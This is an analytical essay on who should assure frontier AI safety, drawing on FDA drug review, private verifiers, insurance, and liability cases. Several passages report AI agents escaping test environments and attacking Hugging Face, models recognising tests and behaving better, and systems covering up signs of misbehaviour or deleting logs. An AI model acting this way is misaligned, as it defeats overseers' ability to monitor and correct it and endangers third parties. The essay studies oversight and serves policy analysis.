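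When the trials end, the company sends the FDA data on individual patients as well as its own analysis. FDA statisticians rerun the analysis and try other reasonable methods to see whether the result holds. Medical reviewers read the records of patients who died or dropped out. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and compare the original records with what the company submitted. The agency can refuse approval, and the company can't sell the drug without it.

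The case of the painkiller celecoxib (Celebrex) shows how full data can change a reviewer's conclusion. In 2000, a medical journal published a large trial in which the drug seemed easier on the stomach than older painkillers. The article covered only the first six months. FDA reviewers had data from the whole trial, which lasted longer, and over that period they found no clear advantage on the trial's main measure, serious ulcer complications. Even a careful reader with expertise in statistics couldn't have discovered this from the article.

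The FDA can still miss the same harms as the company, because both analyze data from the same patients. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one in 10,000 patients. A trial that gave it to 3,000 people would have only about a 26% chance of including such a case. No re-analysis can find a reaction that didn't occur in the trial, so the FDA also collects reports of harm after a drug goes on sale.

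Access to the data does not guarantee a good decision either. In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The agency's own statistical reviewer had re-analysed the data and found the evidence insufficient, and none of its outside advisers had voted that the drug was effective, but senior officials gave more weight to other evidence. Congressional investigators later criticised the FDA's unusually close cooperation with Biogen, which had included a joint briefing document for the advisers. Biogen stopped selling the drug in 2024.

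This kind of review is expensive and slow. The FDA employs thousands of people to review and monitor drugs, and an application with clinical data costs the sponsor more than $4 million in fees. The agency aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within about a year of submission, and a priority review within about eight months. The trials often take years. At the current pace of releases, a frontier developer would have newer models ready long before a standard review of an earlier one ended.

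### Which parts of drug review could work for AI

Some of the FDA's methods would take much less time when applied to AI evaluations. A developer and a reviewer could agree on the tests, the number of attempts and the threshold before anyone saw a score. This would have prevented the dispute about whether twelve break-ins out of a hundred was a reassuring result. The developer could also hand over all its logs, including those from tests it left out of its report, and the reviewer could recalculate the results in days.

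AI reviewers can even repeat the experiment, which the FDA usually can't. The agency won't give a drug to another 3,000 patients just because it doubts a trial. But an evaluator with enough access and computing power can rerun all hundred break-ins over a weekend, with better tools and more attempts, so she doesn't have to trust the developer's data or wait years for her own.

Other parts depend on conditions that AI doesn't yet meet. The pill sold in a pharmacy contains the same molecule that passed the trials, but a developer may update a model or connect it to new tools within weeks of testing it. Evaluators also don't agree on how to measure a model's willingness to deceive, whereas doctors broadly agree on how to count heart attacks. Finally, a model can recognise a test and behave better because of it, which a drug can't do.

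In the United States, a public agency, the FDA, makes the final decision on medical devices. Europe leaves much of the equivalent work to private organizations called notified bodies, a system that was criticized in the litigation over defective breast implants. Frontier AI evaluators lack both the powers of a notified body and the staff of the FDA.

A regulator that wanted to copy the FDA would probably have to be selective. It could agree on tests in advance for every major model but save the full re-analysis for models that seem much more capable than their predecessors or that come close to a dangerous threshold. It would need its own way to identify those models, because relying on developers to identify them would create the same problem the FAA had with MCAS.

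## Can outside review replace the developer's own assurance?

Drug companies run their own trials, and the FDA decides whether the results are good enough. People who say that AI developers shouldn't grade their own homework may want the same division of labour, or they may want somebody else to do the homework too. Replacing the developer's assurance could mean any of the following:

- Outsiders run the safety tests, so the developer no longer has to.
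- Outsiders decide whether the results show that the system is safe enough.
- Outsiders keep the system safe from day to day by watching what it does, limiting what it can reach and shutting it off when something goes wrong.

A person could accept one of these and reject the rest. At the fictional company with the break-in model, an evaluator could run all hundred practice break-ins without judging whether twelve successes are too many, and a regulator could make that judgment without testing the model. Neither would know what to do if the filters failed outside working hours.

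### The trouble with leaving it to the developer

The usual argument for replacing the developer's own assurance is conflict of interest. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares AI with aircraft, drugs and company accounts, where the firm with the most at stake doesn't get the final say. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't support full replacement. In these industries outsiders make the final judgement, or are supposed to, but companies still do most of the work themselves, as when Boeing tests its planes or a listed company keeps its own books.

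Confirmation bias would be a problem even if nobody at the company owned shares in it. People who have spent a year making a model safe expect it to be safe, and they tend to read unclear evidence as a sign that it is. The staff who told the engineer that two hours was a generous limit probably believed it. An outsider would be more likely to ask for a second attempt.

Outside reviewers also have expectations, especially about a developer they have agreed with before. In this example, the person who doubted the test was an employee. Bias is a good reason to bring in reviewers with different expectations, but it does little to justify removing the developer's own staff from the review.

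### Running the tests

A government can test for some dangers better than the developer can. If an intelligence agency knows an unpublished way to attack a power grid, it can check whether a model finds the same method, but it can't share that test with the developer without revealing the method. Representative Gottheimer cites this advantage in arguing that outside groups can't replace government review, according to MeriTalk.

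He compares the government with private testers, so his argument doesn't show that the government could manage without the developer. Under his own bill, the NSA would start with the safety tests it receives from the developer. Clearances also matter for cyberattacks and weapons, which the bill covers, but they would probably be little use for finding out whether a model deceives the company that trained it.

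Somebody has to decide what to look for before anyone can test a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. Tests supply evidence mainly for the analysis. Planning depends on facts about the model, its data, the organisation and the intended uses, and the developer has most of these facts. Ziosi and colleagues also find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so outsiders with other experience could improve the plan, though they would have trouble writing it without the developer.

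Outside reviewers need some facts that come only from training a model or using it inside the company. For instance, METR learned about the pressure on Anthropic's model reasoning because Anthropic went back and investigated its own training. Outsiders also learn a lot from employees, who may have reasons to keep quiet. CNBC (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for what the company called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If that is true, evaluators may not hear which tests they should run.

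Outside evaluators also have little time. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing Astra's biology skills before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

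A law could fix much of this by guaranteeing evaluators a month for testing. But if a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, a four-week test would take a quarter of the time before the next one, and smaller updates would arrive in between. The developer can test a model while still building it, which outsiders usually can't do.

Outside review even a month before release may come too late. In January 2025, METR argued that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing just before release is inadequate for managing the risk (METR, *Updates*). Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. For misalignment, METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company, like its *Frontier Risk Report*, much more promising than a report on one model at its release.

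Periodic assessment still leaves most days uncovered. During a long training run, somebody has to test the intermediate versions as they appear and decide whether to continue. An outside evaluator could do this if she had enough staff, complete access and a permanent place on site. But she would then be doing the job of the developer's safety team while working for a different employer, and the engineers who had to fix the faults she found would know less about them than they do now.

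Changing who runs the tests doesn't make them any better, and their limits affect a government laboratory as much as a company. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming too aware of their situation for anyone to evaluate how they behave when they think nobody is watching.

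Outside tests therefore can't generally replace the developer's own. The exceptions are tests for a few dangers that depend on secret knowledge, which the developer couldn't run anyway. For all other dangers, outside tests are a useful addition because they can expose flaws that the developer's evidence doesn't show.

### Judging the results

The case for taking away the developer's final say is much stronger. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is one of the most complete plans for giving that decision to the government. It would cover any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

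Government teams would test these developers' models. A standing team would also inspect how each company works, much as a Federal Reserve team supervises the largest American banks. ARI wants both because testing can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, while inspectors can find out that the company never ran the test. Inspection partly answers the objection that outsiders see only the product.

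ARI also distinguishes compliance from adequacy, which reviews often conflate. A competent private firm could judge compliance, such as whether the fictional company's filters meet its 99% rule. But ARI would never let the government delegate the judgment of adequacy, which in this case is whether 99% is enough.

Outside review makes sense even if officials know no more than the engineers. Deciding whether safety is adequate means deciding how much risk people outside the company must bear. That is a political choice, even when it is expressed as a percentage, and a company that profits from the risk has no special right to make it for them.

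The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, says that under the bill licensed private organisations would assess whether each very large developer's framework is adequate, and a third-party auditor would certify that each large developer follows its own framework. ARI and the bill's supporters therefore agree that developers shouldn't make the final judgement on adequacy, but ARI would keep that judgement inside government, while the bill would give it to the licensed private organisations.

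Neither plan would eliminate self-assessment, so even the best case for government examination supports only a stronger second layer of review. Under ARI's plan, a developer would still write its framework, choose its thresholds, explain why its tests are sufficient and name an officer responsible for all of this. The government would set minimum standards and could reject the result.

### Are there enough people to do it?

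ARI expects a government examiner to run short of time before skill. It thinks the number of developers, models and risks will grow until the government probably can't examine everything continuously. At that point, ARI would let accredited private verifiers take over part of the compliance work. The government would still do some of the examinations in every field so that its staff stayed skilled enough to check the verifiers.

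ARI may be too confident that government examiners would have the necessary skill. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. ARI proposes dedicated funding for examiners and special hiring and pay rules similar to those of a national laboratory. These would help, but government salaries would still have to compete with private ones.

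The funding doesn't exist yet. A House draft of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If an examiner costs $400,000 a year with overheads (a guess), that would pay for 250 people and leave nothing for computing. This is about the scale that *Public vs Private Bodies* suggests a large jurisdiction might need. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money later. The sponsors have since split the draft into eleven bills, and none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

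Private evaluators have grown quickly from a very small base. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. Commitments may cover several years, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific tests of model performance, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

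METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, however, and six of them already work inside Anthropic. Placing six people at each of the four companies in its May risk report would take 24, or about half its staff. Hiring currently seems to limit METR more than funding does. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its funding.

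Small organisations also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with enough access to replace a developer's tests would be a far more attractive target and would need security as strong as the developer's.

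### Who picks the reviewer, and who pays?

A reviewer who takes over the final judgement from a developer must be independent of it, and METR has done more than most to ensure this. It is funded mostly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept gifts from people who work at frontier developers. OpenAI didn't pay for the Hugging Face inquiry.

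METR accepts large amounts of free computing from the companies whose models it tests. According to NPR, it has acknowledged that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that some of METR's staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and that several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk.

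An outside evaluator's ties to developers and donors can bias it in different directions. Free computing from a developer gives the evaluator a reason to go easy on that developer, while donors who fear an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming findings. Former employees of a developer may feel loyal to it, or may have left because they stopped trusting it. It would be hard to staff an evaluator entirely with people who understand frontier training but have never worked at a frontier developer.

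Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is more awkward. In September, Anthropic announced that people from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Anthropic chose the firm and pays it directly. Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this as a possible conflict. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent, although it favours pooled or government funding in the long run.

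The auditor Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites this case and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies. At 2025 levels, a contribution of 0.05% of spending on AI infrastructure and equipment would have raised between $10 million and $50 million from each top company.

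The fund would stop a company from punishing a reviewer by taking its business elsewhere. But the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, would set it up, and companies would join voluntarily, so the largest contributor could leave if it disliked the findings. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would need a law.

### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating problem

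The main alternative to government examination is a market of state-licensed private verifiers. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes a version of the idea and helped with the FRONTIER Act, argues that no law can keep up with a technology that changes this fast and is hard to measure. Competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed.

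Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI verifiers with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate the packages. An agency that refused the top rating could lose the bank to a more lenient competitor, so agencies gave top ratings to packages that didn't deserve them. The agencies had government approval, much as AI verifiers would. Being strict would have lost them customers at once, while the penalties for being lenient came years later and were never large enough to threaten them.

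Shopping around can do damage even when every verifier is honest. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 for a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Suppose that five verifiers each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, that their mistakes are independent, and that a developer can sound out all of them before it hires one. The chance that at least one would pass the model is:

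1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A market of verifiers who are each right 80% of the time could approve two-thirds of unsafe models. Requiring that the regulator receive every preliminary opinion would prevent much of this.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, partly agrees with the criticism. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large developers for income might start "rubber-stamping". His remedy is to license evaluators, but Scholl doubts that the threat of losing a licence is strong enough. Scholl notes that the auditors of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000, and that governments avoid destroying large accounting firms because there are so few. AI has even fewer qualified evaluators, so a regulator might hesitate to close one.

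Assigning verifiers to developers at random would stop developers from shopping for one, but Scholl objects that it would also end the competition that is meant to improve verifiers. This objection is weaker than his others because, by his own account, many customers would choose the quickest and cheapest verifier, and losing that kind of competition would do little harm. A regulator could also reward quality by giving more work to verifiers whose results hold up when someone repeats their tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors respond to such arrangements, although it changed several things at once.

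ARI proposes a compromise for when enough good verifiers exist. For each type of risk, the developer would pick one verifier and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would lead to further scrutiny. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a verifier could earn only a limited share of its revenue from any one developer. ARI admits that no healthy market for verifiers exists today and that one may never appear.

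### Making insurers pay for mistakes

An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to verifiers that developers select and pay. An insurer has its own money at stake. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $1 billion and puts the chance of paying the full amount at 1% a year. It expects to lose $10 million a year and sets its premium a little higher. If a careless assessor has missed a fault that raises the chance to 5%, the expected loss is actually $50 million a year. The insurer therefore has a reason to want a strict assessor, while the developer may not.

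Other versions spread the cost differently. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on the run's risk. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make developers share the cost of each other's catastrophes. They might then form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and monitor one another. Rivals understand the technology better than any insurer, though they might also agree to be lenient with each other.

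Insurance works best for harms that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for, but frontier AI assessments mostly concern harms that are neither. If a disaster cost $100 billion, the insurer in the example would still pay only $1 billion, so it has no more reason to prevent that disaster than one that cost $1 billion. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers lack data on the frequency and size of AI losses. It recommends that Congress prepare to cover catastrophic losses that the private market can't absorb. That might make insurance available, but the government would pay for those losses instead of the insurer.

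A writer for LawAI who works for a company that insures AI risk also questions whether insurers will reduce harm or merely use legal manoeuvres to shield their customers from liability.

| Scheme | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developers can look for a lenient one |
| ARI's final phase | Developer picks one, government assigns another | Developers, through the regulator's fund | Too few good verifiers exist |
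| Common fund of Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | Mainly developers, in line with their spending | Companies can refuse to join |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the developer picks | Developer, through its premium | Insurers can't cover or easily price a catastrophe |

An outside body can take over the final judgement of whether a system is safe enough, and for the most dangerous systems it probably should. Of these arrangements, the one that seems the most defensible is where a public regulator decides whether a system is safe enough, private verifiers check compliance, and no developer chooses or pays its own verifier. The developer still has to judge its system first, because it makes hundreds of smaller decisions, such as whether to continue a training run or let employees use a new version, before any outsider has results to review.

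### Keeping the system under control

Keeping a system safe takes continued work after a safety decision. Somebody has to respond to alarms, withdraw an agent's permissions, repair a filter that criminals have learned to evade, and find every running copy of a model that misbehaves. This work requires people who know the system and can change it within minutes.

An outside body can order a developer to stop training or using a model. In an emergency, ARI would let senior officials halt a model's training or use, or recall the model. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The company's own staff would still have to carry it out, as Anthropic's did in June when it disabled two models after the Commerce Department's letter. Britain's offshore regulator can likewise refuse a platform's safety case, but it doesn't run the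 platform.

Outsiders can also find weaknesses in the controls. METR staff have done this at Anthropic and, together with Redwood Research, at OpenAI, but they left the developers to fix them. If METR had taken over the monitoring, it would have been responsible for how well the monitoring worked, and someone else would have had to review METR.

Outside review depends on the developer's controls, because these produce much of the evidence. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up signs of misbehaviour and that companies should protect the tools they use to observe these systems as carefully as other critical security systems. If an agent can delete its own logs, a later reviewer may find nothing wrong.

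Outside review therefore cannot replace the developer's continuing control. The developer also loses most of that control when it publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and neither the developer nor a regulator can recall every copy. For such a model, the judgement before publication matters more than any later check.

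## Who is accountable when each layer relied on the other?

A company or official is accountable for a decision if somebody can make them explain it and can impose consequences when the explanation isn't good enough. A developer that answers a non-profit evaluator's questions but faces no penalty for a bad answer is only partly accountable.

Suppose the reviewer of the fictional company's break-in model had been less careful. She found the assessment well argued and accepted its claim that the model breaks into fewer than twenty of the hundred networks, and the company released the model. Six months later, a criminal used it to try to break into each of a bank's systems fifty times, and the bank lost $100 million.

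The bank asks who is responsible, and the answers it gets may all be true. The engineer says he objected to testing each network only once. The writers say they recorded his objection in an appendix. The head of safety says the main text didn't mention the objection and that an outside expert had agreed with the conclusion. The reviewer says she relied on the company's count, which the company had confirmed in writing.

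### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. He rejected two common answers. Blaming whoever is at the top often punishes someone who knew little about the mistake. Blaming the whole organisation leaves each person with so little of the blame that nobody has much reason to behave differently.

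One approach is to ask about each person separately whether what they did, or failed to do, contributed to the result and, if so, whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the person should have known better. It is also a poor excuse to claim that somebody else would have done the same thing.

By this test, the head of safety has a weak defense, because he approved a document that contained the objection. The reviewer could have asked for the logs, so she has a good excuse only if the company refused to provide them. The engineer has the best defense of the four, although he could have told the reviewer how far the model got when he let it retry over a weekend.

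It can be hard to tell who is responsible even within a single developer. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its work on catastrophic risks among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. That reporting line would give outsiders one person to question.

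An outside evaluator adds a second organisation, whose tests sometimes create risks of their own. OpenAI has described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cyber tests run by two outside partners. It attributed the incidents to the test configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. If a model had damaged someone's computers during such a test, the evaluator could have blamed the model, and the developer the test environment.

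### Three rules for one false claim

The law can't remove the many hands, but it can decide in advance who pays. To see why this matters, suppose that ten attempts per network would have cost the company $2 million in work and delay, and would have cut the chance of the bank's loss from 5% to 1%. The expected loss would have fallen by $4 million:

(0.05 − 0.01) × $100 million = $4 million

The extra testing is worth its cost to society, but the company gains from it only if it expects to pay at least half of any loss. The table compares three rules under which the company would expect to pay different shares.

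| | Developer keeps full responsibility | Approval shields the developer | Hired verifier certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain the claim | The company; the reviewer if a court calls her | The company before approval; the regulator afterwards | The company and the verifier |
| Whom the bank can sue | The company | Often nobody | The company; the verifier only in some countries |
| Who risks a sanction | The company | The company if it deceived the regulator; officials, politically | The company; the verifier, which may lose its licence |
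| Developer's reason to check | To avoid paying for harm | To win approval | To win the certificate, and to avoid paying if it remains liable |
| Reviewer's reason to check | Mainly reputation | Fear of public blame | Reputation, weighed against the fear of losing a customer |

### When the developer stays responsible

American courts usually treat safety regulations as a minimum. Compliance is some evidence that a company was careful, but a jury can still find that a reasonable company would have done more. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld a damages award against a drug company to a patient who lost part of an arm because of an injection, although the FDA had approved the drug's warning label.

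The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that legal requirements caused the defect, but an approval alone is not a defence. The directive covers harm to people and their private property, so the bank couldn't claim under it.

California likewise sued the developer, OpenAI, and not the outsiders who had examined it. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claims OpenAI missed signs that its agents were escaping the test environment while it assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight.

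California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and it listed the publication of independent reports among the steps it had taken since the attack. Those reports may help show that it responded responsibly, but nobody outside OpenAI had approved the tests beforehand, so the case won't settle how much an outside approval would count in court.

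Full responsibility gives the fictional company a good reason to run the extra attempts. It gives the reviewer less reason to be careful, because she loses little if she is wrong. The company's incentive also weakens when the harm exceeds what it can pay. A developer worth $10 billion has as much to lose from a $10 billion disaster as from a $100 billion one.

### When approval is a shield

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of medical devices that had passed the FDA's full premarket review. Charles Riegel had sued after a balloon catheter burst in his coronary artery. The Court relied on a clause in the medical device law. Prescription drug law has no equivalent clause, which is why the drug company in *Wyeth* lost a year later.

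A serious argument for such a shield is that a regulator can weigh the patients a device saves against those it injures, while a jury sees only an injured patient. The Court also noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on an average full review, compared with about 20 on the quicker clearance that most devices received. In 1996 it had refused to extend the shield to devices that received only the quicker clearance.

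Under this rule, the fictional company would run ten attempts per network only if the regulator demanded them, because the extra attempts could raise the score above twenty and the company could lose its approval. Lying to the regulator would be risky, but the bank might not be able to sue over the lie. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in *Buckman* that patients couldn't sue under state law for fraud on the FDA, because policing such fraud is the agency's job.

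The bank couldn't easily sue the regulator either. The US government allows some negligence claims against itself, but not over decisions that involve policy discretion. After a fire on a Boeing 707 killed 123 people in 1973, the airline and victims' families sued over the FAA's certification of the plane. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the FAA was free to rely on spot checks of the manufacturer's work, and that courts couldn't second-guess this choice.

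An agency has less protection from lawsuits when it ignores a specific duty. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that had paralysed their child, because they claimed that officials had licensed it without receiving the required test data. So a law that requires an AI regulator to "review" assessments would probably not give the bank a claim, but one that requires it to rerun a sample of failed tests might. However, the prospect of lawsuits could lead agencies to resist such precise duties.

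Other legal systems also limit claims against regulators. British statutes generally protect financial regulators from claims for damages unless the regulator acted in bad faith. People harmed by a decision of the EU's AI Office could seek damages from the EU, but they would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals.

These limits have a purpose, since a regulator that had to pay for every failure it missed might approve nothing. But if approval protects the developer and immunity protects the regulator, the bank bears a loss that both were better placed to prevent.

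### The verifier that never checked the invoices

Private verifiers have no such immunity, but suing one can be difficult. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. By the time French inspectors exposed this in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. PIP went bankrupt, and a court convicted its founder of fraud.

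EU law required PIP to have a notified body assess its quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence that the company wasn't using the approved gel. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed this.

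In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But once they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take every step needed to meet their obligations. The court agreed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when a patient can claim damages.

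Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, finding no sign that should have alerted TÜV Rheinland. French courts disagreed with one another for years. A court in Toulon found the firm liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest court reopened the case in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the firm negligent in 2021. Although the women were suing over the same factory and visits, their chances depended heavily on where they sued.

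A duty that begins only with a warning sign can also discourage a verifier from looking for one. In the cyber example, the logs showed a warning sign in that three of the twelve successes were on hard networks. A verifier that never opened the logs could say it had seen nothing suspicious. EU law now partly addresses this problem by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device manufacturers at least once every five years.

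A hired verifier has little financial reason to do more. Suppose running the ten attempts itself would cost $200,000, and the most it can lose is its $500,000 fee. The work would reduce its expected loss by only $20,000 (4% of $500,000). Making it liable for the bank's whole loss would give it a much stronger reason, but few small evaluators could get insurance for that, and a non-profit with fifty staff couldn't pay $100 million. A penalty of several times the fee, for carelessness but not for honest mistakes, might be a reasonable compromise.

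### Should certification protect a developer from lawsuits?

Some proposals for licensed AI verifiers, including the first version of California's SB 813, would give certified developers partial protection from lawsuits. Scholl describes the usual arrangement as voluntary, with developers who join shielded from certain kinds of liability. A related federal bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, would have offered developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors use their models, if they published the models' technical details.

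The best argument for protection is that a voluntary scheme needs a reward, because without one the careless developers are the least likely to join. Protection would also give developers a clearer idea of what the law expects. Courts have not settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model, so a jury would otherwise decide after something had gone wrong. Protection might also make developers more candid, because their lawyers would have less reason to discourage staff from writing down doubts.

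Scholl's main objection is that bad certificates harm people who were not party to the agreement. When an auditor approves false accounts, lenders and shareholders share the loss. Buyers of financial products or buildings have some reason to want strict checks, but he thinks some AI customers may prefer a lenient verifier because the developer can then concentrate on features. He also criticises Fathom's version for omitting Hadfield and Clark's proposal to let a private regulator impose real penalties on a developer. Under Fathom's version, a dissatisfied verifier can only withdraw its certificate, and it loses the income if it does.

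Partial protection can change behaviour more than one might expect. Suppose the fictional company would normally have an 80% chance of paying for the bank's loss. The extra attempts would save it $3.2 million on average, more than the $2 million they cost. If a certificate reduces that chance to 30%, the average saving falls to $1.2 million, and the company has no financial reason to run the extra attempts.

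The case for protection therefore depends on how good the certificate is. The FDA's full review may justify protection, but four days of testing by a verifier is closer to the 20-hour clearance that the Supreme Court found insufficient. Legislators who want to reward certification could limit the protection to risks the verifier itself tested, and withdraw it if the developer withheld evidence or changed the model. A weaker form of protection would be a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the bank could rebut with the engineer's objection.

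### What the two layers may tell each other, and the public

To decide who is at fault, outsiders need to know what each party knew, but confidentiality agreements often prevent them from finding out. METR signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic for its 2025 review, so Anthropic could read the text before publication. METR thought this arrangement was reasonable, given what it had seen. They had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the text for confidential information but not seek to approve the conclusions. Anthropic kept to this understanding, but it would have been hard to enforce in a dispute because it was informal.

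METR published the questions on its assurance checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, so the public couldn't compare them with any facts that emerged later. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, a sensible precaution because many of them would know things that METR didn't. It also asked whether any employee had formally reported concerns. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risks, which METR had to take on good faith.

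A developer can also limit what a reviewer is accountable for by limiting what the reviewer examines. In September, a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they had focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, so nobody could fairly blame them for missing what happened in May. But a reader who knew only that METR had investigated might assume that it had examined everything.

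OpenAI kept considerable control in its November agreements too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and that none of the four assessments will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI would still be accountable for any breach of those commitments, but these assessors probably wouldn't find it.

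Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts with evaluators preserve whistleblowing rights and include a safe harbour, meaning a promise that the developer won't sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Without these protections, an evaluator who finds something alarming may have to choose between keeping quiet and risking a lawsuit.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry.

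The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team suspected the researchers of passing secrets about model design to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the inquiry's three investigators. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

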